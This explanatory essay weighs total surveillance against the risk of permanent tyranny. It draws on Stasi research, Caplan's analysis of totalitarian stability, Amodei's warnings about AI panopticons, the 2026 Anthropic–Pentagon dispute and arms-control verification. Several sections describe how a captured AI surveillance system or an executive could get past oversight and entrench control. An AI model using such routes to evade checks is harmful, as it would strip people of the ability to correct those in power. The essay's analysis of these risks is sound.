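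Small effects under partial surveillance may not predict what total surveillance would do. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who weigh their wish to dissent against the punishment they expect. Under perfect surveillance, it no longer matters how much dissent someone wants to express. People who are bold enough defy the authority, and everyone else censors themselves completely. The model assumes that the authority punishes dissent. A system run as intended would not, but people could still censor themselves if they didn't believe that.

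### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence of long-term harm comes from East Germany, which did punish dissent. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers in a country of roughly 17 million people. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The regime used what it learned to arrest some people and to deny others promotion or a university place.

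Comparing heavily and lightly watched areas could be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) therefore compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district's Stasi office chose its own surveillance strategy, while the government in East Berlin decided almost everything else. The counties the Stasi later watched more closely had not differed from their neighbours in voter turnout or unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s. The paper assigns people to the county where they lived in 1989 and uses survey data on them up to 2010, including those who moved.

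The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 inhabitants. The table shows the estimated effect of 14 more, which is one standard deviation. Standard deviation measures how much counties typically differ.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 of a standard deviation lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
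| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The loss of trust was modest, but people still reported it in surveys in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. The income loss is about what the economists would expect from 0.6 fewer years of schooling, and they trace much of it to people getting less education. They link this lower level of education to the loss of trust, but it may also be because the regime kept suspected critics out of university.

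These results reflect everything the Stasi did, including betrayal by friends and punishment of critics' families. A freedom tag would replace the informer with software, so the woman would have no reason to suspect her sister. Lichter and colleagues give strong evidence that secret informing damaged East German society, but their evidence applies less to cameras that everyone knows about, run by an honest government.

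### Law-breaking and social progress

Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, argue that total enforcement would also prevent societies from correcting bad laws. They expect AI systems to work like speed cameras for every rule, identifying and fining a jaywalker or litterer on the spot. Some practices that people now accept, such as same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Opinion changed before the law did, and Penney and Schneier argue that while these practices were still illegal, a counterculture had to live differently and show others that morality could change. If surveillance deters that experiment, they write, "social progress becomes impossible".

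The history of same-sex relationships in England partly supports them. In the early 1950s sex between men was a crime there even in private. The government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden in 1954 to review the law. Its witnesses included an eye surgeon and the director of a Cambridge museum, both homosexual, who testified under pseudonyms. The committee recommended in 1957 that private acts between consenting men should no longer be a crime, and Parliament changed the law ten years later. Under total surveillance these two witnesses might have gone to prison long before anyone asked for their evidence, and other men would have found it much harder to meet.

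But punishment also contributed to reform. Another witness was the journalist Peter Wildeblood, whose trial and imprisonment in 1954 had increased public unease about the law. In the United States, police arrested two men in a Texas bedroom in 1998, and their appeal led the Supreme Court to strike down the country's remaining sodomy laws in 2003. President Ulysses Grant had said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. Strict enforcement could well have worked for marijuana, because punishing tens of millions of users would have turned their families against the law too. It would probably not have worked for a small and despised minority.

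Reformers can also learn from places where a practice is legal. France had stopped punishing sodomy in 1791, so English campaigners did not need secret law-breaking to show that a country could survive the change. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, but Penney and Schneier's argument still has force for practices that are rare and illegal almost everywhere.

### The benefits of being watched

Penney and Schneier quote Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle, as saying, "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." They mean this as a warning, but someone whose home has been burgled twice might welcome it. So might a woman whose husband beats her, since privacy protected violent husbands as well as homosexual couples.

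Ordinary cameras seem to reduce some crimes. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, combined forty years of studies and found about 13 per cent less crime where cameras operated than in comparison areas. The effect was clearest in car parks, and they found no significant reduction in violent crime. A system with a camera on everyone and officers ready to respond could prevent more crime, but these studies cannot show how much more.

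Surveillance could also make punishment milder. By the threshold used earlier, a penalty must be at least G(1 − p)/p to deter a crime that brings a gain of G. If a thief can steal $1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to be worth $19,000 on top of returning the money. At 95 per cent, $53 is enough. But governments would have to choose to reduce their penalties. Legislators set many existing fines assuming that most offenders would escape. If cameras caught every jaywalker and the fines stayed the same, people would face far more punishment than before.

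Observation might also make it easier for strangers to deal with each other. A passenger and a driver who have never met may agree to share a car because an app records the journey. This is consistent with the East German findings, because the app records both people openly, while an informer gave his friends a reason to doubt everyone. But the passenger is relying on the record more than on the driver, and might trust him less than before if the app stopped working.

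Some people want more surveillance where crime is high. In 2016 Detroit launched a scheme with eight petrol stations that paid for cameras linked to police headquarters, and hundreds of businesses later joined. This shows demand from business owners, though not necessarily from everyone they film. Support for monitoring private messages varies widely. Karpa cites surveys in which 31.6 per cent of people in Kazakhstan and 60.6 per cent in China said the government should have the right to monitor all emails and other information exchanged online. These answers are hard to interpret because people who censor themselves may also do so with pollsters. Karpa suggests that approval may partly be a way of coping with being monitored.

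### Redaction and a short list of forbidden acts

The blurring and anonymity that Bostrom proposes would spare the woman some embarrassment, and if no human ever saw her conversation, part of Benn's objection would lose its force. She would still have to wear a recorder around her neck. For republicans, it matters most who can remove the blurring. If officials can do so whenever they like, they have the same power as before. Requiring a court order and allowing appeals would limit that power.

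Bostrom's panel of 100 random citizens also takes the decision away from officials, but it would protect unpopular minorities badly. If one citizen in ten wanted to investigate a practice, the panel would reach the required ten votes about 55 per cent of the time. In England in the early 1950s, a panel watching two men in a bedroom would almost certainly have reached ten votes.

Limiting the system to acts that nearly everyone condemns has the same weakness, because nearly everyone can be wrong. A limit based on harm, covering acts such as preparing to kill large numbers of people, would have left those two men alone. It would answer most of the argument from social progress, as long as the authorities kept to it. But the software would still have to examine everything to find the few acts on the list.

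Such surveillance would also concentrate self-censorship on the subjects closest to mass killing. Wikipedia articles on similar subjects lost readers in 2013, and some of the people who need to read about these subjects work on vaccines or bomb disposal. Publishing exactly what triggers an alarm would reassure most other readers, but plotters would also learn what to avoid. If the authorities kept the triggers secret, a student curious about dirty bombs would have to guess whether reading about them was safe, and might not bother.

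## The risk that the watching system is captured

A short list of forbidden acts protects people only while whoever runs the system keeps to the list. Software that recognises bomb-making could be changed to recognise strike organising, using the same tags, monitoring stations and police units. A government that seized a working High-tech Panopticon, or drifted into abusing it, would start with a better instrument of repression than Hitler or Stalin had, and might use it to stay in power permanently. That would be a lasting tyranny, an oppressive order that nobody can remove from within or from outside. If total surveillance makes such a tyranny likely enough, it replaces the catastrophe it was meant to prevent with another one.

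### How tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks how long such an order could survive. He writes about totalitarian regimes, which use terror to try to remake their citizens. Ordinary dictatorships are less ambitious and have often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian regimes did not. Caplan asks whether they were inherently short-lived or just unlucky.

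Nazi Germany ended after less than thirteen years because other countries defeated it. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and his own generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life. Their systems softened afterwards because their successors were unwilling to go on as before. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely privatised Chinese farming in practice. In 1985 the Soviet leadership, which was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed, and six years later the Soviet Union no longer existed.

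Popular revolt mattered less than one might expect. Caplan notes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Even in East Germany, which looks like an exception, the change at the top in Moscow came first. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising there in 1953, but they stayed in their barracks when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, despite the Stasi and its informers. The police let the marchers pass, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open.

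Caplan thinks the new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see this firsthand. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad, and it eventually falls so far behind that foreigners can remove it at little risk.

### Which ways out a worldwide system would close

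This dilemma disappears if there are no freer countries left. A totalitarian world state could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century. Separate national panopticons would therefore offer no protection if every government running one became tyrannical. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people who dislike a world government would have nowhere to emigrate to.

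| Way out | Example | Effect of a worldwide watching system |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Leipzig, 1989 | Police could stop the organisers before a crowd formed |
| A change of leaders | Khrushchev, Deng, Gorbachev | Rulers could screen possible successors for doubts |
| Defeat from outside | Nazi Germany, 1945 | One world system would leave no outside power |
| The example of freer neighbours | Soviet officials who saw the West | No freer country would exist |

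Caplan himself doubts that better surveillance alone would prolong tyranny, because revolt was never the main threat to such regimes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tyranny has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling to a revolt, a 3 per cent chance of softening under new leaders and a 1.5 per cent chance of losing a war. It would last 20 years on average. Surveillance that made revolt impossible would extend that only to about 22 years. But if the system covered the whole world, nobody could invade, and if the lack of freer neighbours also cut the chance of softening to 0.5 per cent, the average would rise to 200 years.

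Caplan sees the secret sceptic inside the ruling party as the main danger to a regime. In 2008 he thought brain scans or genetic tests might one day find such people, and that life-extending medicine might spare a dictator the problem of succession. Cheap AI weakens his distinction between surveillance and brain scans. If an official wears a freedom tag for thirty years, it records nearly everything he says to his wife and friends, and software could search those recordings for doubts he has never voiced in public.

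### Rulers who need fewer helpers

Autocrats also need people to carry out their orders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this limits repression, because people often refuse to be as inhumane as their rulers want. AI would remove that limit. Amodei imagines a "true panopticon" in which armed drones follow every citizen and a system reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

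He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI. Democracies have safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens, but these might fail if only a few people were needed to operate the tools. He also fears that several powers could each have strong AI, with none able to conquer the others and each repressing its own population. This would be Orwell's world again, and citizens could not escape it by revolting, since they would have no comparable AI with which to defend themselves.

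Amodei has a commercial interest in this debate. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and his first remedy, refusing to sell advanced chips to China, would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. But he lists AI companies among the possible tyrants. A better objection is that earlier technologies did not have the effects Orwell predicted. Caplan notes that fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise. AI could help dissidents too, if they can run it on computers that the government doesn't control.

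### A single point of failure

Immanuel Kant preferred many separate states to a single world state, even though he thought their rivalry amounted to a condition of war. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy becomes a "soulless despotism" and finally collapses into anarchy. He wanted peace to rest on a balance between competing states.

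Kant's despotism at least ends, though badly, because no ruler can govern effectively at such a distance. Automated surveillance makes that end less certain, because a tag on the far side of the world would send data to the capital as quickly as one in the next street, and would work in any language.

Bostrom accepts much of this and warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". He writes that if a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Brewer also objects to single points of failure, even in a system that good people run well.

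Suppose a surveillance system has a 10 per cent chance of falling permanently into a tyrant's hands. If one system covers the world, the chance that everyone ends up under tyranny is 10 per cent. If five blocs run separate systems and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one bloc falls is 41 per cent, but the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. Separate systems therefore make some tyranny more likely and universal tyranny far less likely. In practice the risks would not be independent, since blocs might buy the same software or copy each other's emergency laws.

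In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin democratically, but thought it would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, with no free country left to act as a safety valve. Bostrom had also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the others. Caplan thought modern communications would spread the discovery too quickly for that. Amodei is less confident that they would, because each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader's advantage could grow.

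*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, describes the obstacles a stable totalitarian regime would face. It would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. This is very hard to do from scratch, but building a worldwide surveillance system would already have achieved much of it, for reasons that most people had supported.

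### Weighing one disaster against another

The journalist Robert Wright asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which an international inspector might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan, who quotes him, calls this best-case thinking, because a world government could do great harm for little benefit. The comparison should include the probability and size of both the attack that inspections might prevent and the harm that a world government might do.

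The probabilities below are invented. Let *t* be how bad lasting tyranny is compared with the catastrophe that surveillance is meant to prevent, so *t* = 1 means they are equally bad. The expected loss is the percentage chance of catastrophe plus *t* times the percentage chance of tyranny, so one unit is one per cent of the loss from a catastrophe.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of lasting tyranny | Expected loss | If *t* = 0.25 | If *t* = 1 | If *t* = 6 |
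|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new system | 10% | 1% | 10 + *t* | 10.25 | 11 | 16 |
| Targeted agreement | 5% | 2% | 5 + 2*t* | 5.5 | 7 | 17 |
| Total surveillance | 2% | 10% | 2 + 10*t* | 4.5 | 12 | 62 |

Total surveillance lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8 points and raises that of tyranny by 9, so it is better than no new system only if *t* is below 8/9, or about 0.89. The targeted agreement lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 points and raises that of tyranny by 1, so it is worth having unless tyranny is more than five times as bad as catastrophe. Total surveillance is better than the targeted agreement only if *t* is below 3/8, because the agreement achieves most of the reduction in catastrophic risk with a much smaller increase in the risk of tyranny.

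That last result depends on whether the targeted agreement can find the danger. If anyone could make the weapon from glass and a battery, an agreement that watched a few scarce materials might cut the risk of catastrophe only from 10 to 9 per cent. Total surveillance would then be better than the targeted agreement for any *t* below 7/8. A higher starting risk also favours total surveillance. If the chance of catastrophe were 40 per cent and total surveillance cut it to 8, with the same risk of tyranny, it would be better than no new system for any *t* up to about 3.6. Caplan concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he warns that few problems have turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time.

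The two risks also affect each other. Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept extreme measures after several cities have been destroyed. If half of all catastrophes led to a lasting tyranny, the chance of tyranny with no new system would be 6 per cent instead of 1, and total surveillance would be worth having up to *t* = 1.6. The targeted agreement would lower the chance of tyranny to 4.5 per cent, as well as reducing the risk of catastrophe. A tyranny may also be bad at preventing catastrophes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan notes that people under such rulers are afraid to pass on bad news. If a captured system failed in these ways, the 2 per cent in the table would be too low.

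Nobody knows *t*. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, from which the survivors might recover within a few generations. A tyranny that lasted for thousands of years could easily be worse than that, and Caplan wonders whether an eternal one would be worse than extinction. But a future tyranny might be much milder than Stalin's. Drugs or genetic engineering could make people docile enough for a regime to need little violence, which would probably help it last.

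Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5 per cent. His figure falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses. If uniting the world added 25 points of risk, and lasting totalitarianism were as bad as the catastrophe unification was meant to prevent, unification would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 25 points over the same period to be worthwhile. However, the worlds behind these figures may differ in other ways, so the figures do not measure the effect of unification alone.

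### Draconian limits on AI

A targeted agreement could also bring back the danger of tyranny if it were strict enough. A specialist who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips has argued that draconian measures to slow AI can themselves increase the risk of an irrevocable catastrophe. Whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would have enormous power, and might use it to set up a permanent authoritarian society. He thinks the danger is greatest when democracies are already weakening. His argument is a reply to people who want to slow AI down, who often present the choice as one between a large risk of catastrophe and a short delay in the benefits.

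He rejects the usual comparison between AI chips and uranium. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips, however, have countless legitimate uses. He spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while keeping everyone else's work private, and concluded that there was probably none. He still supports some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers.

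One reader replied that controlling AI would take a world government able to suppress any opposition and even win nuclear wars, since treaties had failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb. The specialist broadly agreed that this described the risk. When another reader labelled his essay as sceptical about the dangers of AI, he said he was warning of a danger that many people were ignoring, the permanent loss of freedom.

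Others expect ordinary regulation to be enough to stop a technology. No American nuclear power plant begun after 1978 came into service until 2023, mostly because regulation made new plants uneconomic, and the United States did not become a police state. Ordinary laws have also largely prevented the genetic modification of human embryos. These are good counterexamples to the claim that stopping a technology always takes tyranny. But they cover decades rather than centuries, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. AI also offers a government far more than a nuclear power plant does, so governments would be more tempted to cheat.

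The table assumes that the targeted agreement raises the chance of tyranny from 1 to 2 per cent, and the dispute is about that increase. If the chance rose to 6 per cent instead, the agreement would be worth having only if tyranny were no worse than catastrophe. The risk depends heavily on how much the controls require inspectors to see and on who employs the inspectors.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

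In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep its AI model, Claude, out of domestic surveillance, and the US government punished it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), directed his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

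The phrase "any lawful use" would allow more than it seems to. Amodei had pointed out a month earlier that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and infer most citizens' loyalties. He called domestic mass surveillance a "bright red line" and supported new laws against it, or even a constitutional amendment.

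Letting a company draw that line is open to serious objections. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and a supplier that can veto a government's policy has unaccountable power. The veto is also weak. Anthropic says it can neither see what officials ask Claude to do on classified systems nor shut the model down there, so it relied on the department to obey the contract. Another supplier could also agree to the terms that Anthropic refused.

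The courts have disagreed with each other. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, according to *supply chain risk* (Gellis and Masnick, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to reconsider (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's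 Case Next?*).

### Courts and warrants

Anthropic won its first order about a month after it refused, which is quick for a court. But it knew what the government had done to it and could afford lawyers. If an official searched a citizen's recordings, the citizen would usually not know there was anything to challenge.

Requiring a warrant before each search avoids this problem, because a judge reviews the request first. If the system flagged 22,000 people a day, about 460 judges working eight-hour days could spend ten minutes on each. Deciding well would be harder, because with a thousand innocent suspects for every plotter, a judge who refused every request would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. With the last destroyed city in mind, a judge might instead approve them all. Judges can also approve an entire programme at once, as the secret American court did with the phone records of most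 of the country.

Warrants mainly restrain officials whose superiors want to obey the law. Under total surveillance, a ruler who ignored a court would also have recordings of the judges' private lives and could use them to pressure the judges.

### Dividing control

Kant thought that even a "race of devils" could govern itself if its members were intelligent, by arranging its constitution so that their selfish aims checked each other. A surveillance system could similarly require several bodies to agree before anyone can search the recordings. If three bodies must all agree, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that corrupt officials control the system falls to 0.1 per cent.

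The same rule makes the system slower to stop an attack. If each keyholder is unreachable or wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the time, at least one will block an urgent search about 14 per cent of the time. Letting any two of the three decide reduces the chance of a blocked search to 0.7 per cent, but raises the chance of corrupt control to 2.8 per cent. If one president appoints all three, the chance of corrupt control could be close to 10 per cent under either rule.

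*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how a leader could get past such checks without a coup. Most people do nothing because each step he takes is ambiguous, and because a subordinate who resists takes a large personal risk and probably cannot stop something his superiors support. By the time the leader's aim is obvious, it may be too late to stop him. The essay adds that Chile was a stable democracy until 1973, so a country's history of stable democracy offers only limited reassurance.

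Existing systems give little reason for confidence in oversight. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. It found that human oversight could fail in democracies as well as autocracies when users didn't follow the rules. Centralised systems under security or military bodies often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, responsibility was spread among so many organisations that none could easily be held to account. Dividing control therefore helps only if each body has a clear duty and can stop the others.

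A system that still needed a million human officers would have one more safeguard, because many of them might refuse to persecute their neighbours. Replacing them with AI would save money but remove that safeguard. Amodei similarly fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button".

### Letting citizens watch back

The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin proposed a more radical safeguard in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, and there are cameras inside police headquarters too. Brin expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, so he argued that the powerful should be as visible as everyone else. Bentham had similarly proposed letting the public into his prison to judge the keeper.

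Citizens can hold the authorities to account by watching them. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, the police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed the officer kneeling on his neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. But she needed a free press to spread the video and a court willing to act on it. Bruce Schneier objected to Brin's proposal in 2008 that equal information does not give people equal power. If a police officer and a citizen learn each other's names, the officer can arrest the citizen, who can only complain.

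The proposal is even less suited to Bostrom's problem. If anyone could look through any camera, a plotter could watch a weapons laboratory at work or learn which preparations prompt a police raid. Citizens, like governments, would need AI to follow eight billion feeds, so a government with more computing power would still see more than they did.

A narrower version would put cameras only on the freedom officers and release the recordings after a year. Journalists could then find out whether the officers had been following opposition politicians, and plotters would learn only last year's triggers. But a government that meant to seize power would have a year to act before the first recordings came out, and could cancel their release in that time.

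## What made narrow arms-control agreements checkable

A targeted agreement gives a would-be tyrant much less to seize than total surveillance does, but it works only if the parties can check each other's compliance. States have been trying to do this with arms agreements for about a century, and the successful agreements each had most of five features. The weapon depended on a chokepoint, a scarce input or step that its makers needed. A clear line separated forbidden acts from permitted ones. There were few actors to watch. Other parties could detect a violation before it became decisive. Inspections revealed little besides any violation.

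### Battleships and aircraft

After the First World War the great powers discussed limits on all their forces but agreed only on large warships. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) capped the ships' size, total tonnage and gun calibre, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists were bound to notice. A navy could secretly exceed the limit by a tonnage too small to matter, but other governments would see any large violation in time to respond.

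Aircraft were different because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. To check a limit, inspectors would have had to go through factories and depots, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany. Even the French, who wanted to be strict with Germany, accepted that those inspections had worked. But Britain refused to allow them at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if the French saw "the bareness of the cupboard". The powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces.

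Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Let p₁ be the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and p₂ the highest that the inspected state can allow without giving its rival a military advantage. An agreement that needs inspectors is possible only if

p₁ ≤ p₂.

Limits on battleships could be checked without intrusive inspections because outsiders could already see enough. Limits on aircraft would have required a lot of inspection (a high p₁) because civilian and military production looked alike. But states could safely accept only a little (a low p₂) because inspectors would have seen so much besides aircraft production.

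### A test ban without inspectors

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect distant explosions in the air, under water or in space, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. The Western powers therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, and the talks became an argument about how many visits to allow each year. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, while the United States suggested 20. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

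The two sides had also misunderstood each other. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept that number. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

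Both three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Neither number came from seismology, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. Suppose, with invented figures, that one secret test is hidden among 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven visits give a 7 per cent chance of finding it, and three give 3 per cent. By the threshold used earlier, even seven would deter only a state that stood to lose more than 13 times what it could gain. If better instruments could rule out 90 of the tremors, the chances would rise to 70 and 30 per cent, a far larger improvement than four extra visits would bring.

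In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect without the other's help. They initialled it ten days after the talks had opened. But the ban left underground testing legal, and American officials began preparing larger underground tests the following month.

Better instruments later expanded what outsiders could check. A network planned to have 300 sensor stations now monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, which were underground. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Satellites also made missile forces easier to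 check. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing the superpowers' missile forces failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded in 1972, because by then each side could count the other's silos from space.

### What nuclear inspectors count

Nearly every state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The IAEA checks this promise by tracking the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need. The plants that make these materials are expensive and hard to hide, so inspectors can count material instead of watching everyone who knows some nuclear physics.

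The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the possibility of someone making a bomb can't be ruled out, according to the official definition quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker reports that critics think these figures are two to eight times too high.

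Inspectors also have to detect missing material in time, so they typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the rules cautiously assume the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs.

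Suppose a store holds 400 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A government that wants 8 kg could empty four cans or take 100 grams from each of 80. A quick radiation reading would expose an empty can, but inspectors would have to check 175 randomly chosen cans to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. Detecting a 5 per cent shortfall takes a slower, more precise measurement, but with 80 cans short, 11 random measurements would give a better than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors therefore make rough checks on many containers and precise checks on a few. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material. In 2022 it spent about $150 million on all its verification work.

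No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found all the material there, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same site. The agency had very little power to inspect anything Iraq had not declared. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

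The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that do must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and other buildings at nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take dust samples elsewhere in the country, since tiny particles may show that someone has handled uranium there. The agency still depends largely on national intelligence services to tell it where to look.

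About 140 states have accepted the protocol, and Baker knows of none that built or ran a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while it applied. Iran did carry out undeclared nuclear activities, and inspectors found uranium particles at three suspect sites. This record is encouraging but far from conclusive, because few states under the protocol seem to have tried to cheat. In 2021 the agency was still working out whether 60 of the 132 states then under the protocol had undeclared material or activities. The agency inspects only selected facilities in the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

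Iraq also shows how inspections can fail even when a state has stopped cheating. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

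Detecting a violation may not stop a determined government. The International Atomic Energy Agency's first inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. After years of diplomacy, North Korea still left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb.

### Missiles at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Satellites alone couldn't verify the ban because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It later realised it could not accept its own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories.

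In the second round, American negotiators asked for continuous access to only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. Inspectors also used radiation detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). This worked because the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

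These agreements were easier to check partly because they had only two parties, with a limited number of missile factories and bases. Baker found that 10 to 28 inspections a year, supported by satellites and regular data exchanges, were enough for the INF Treaty and the later START treaties on long-range weapons. Inspectors mostly counted items and measured their length. The 2010 New START treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors checked a missile by counting its warheads under soft covers that hid their exact shape.

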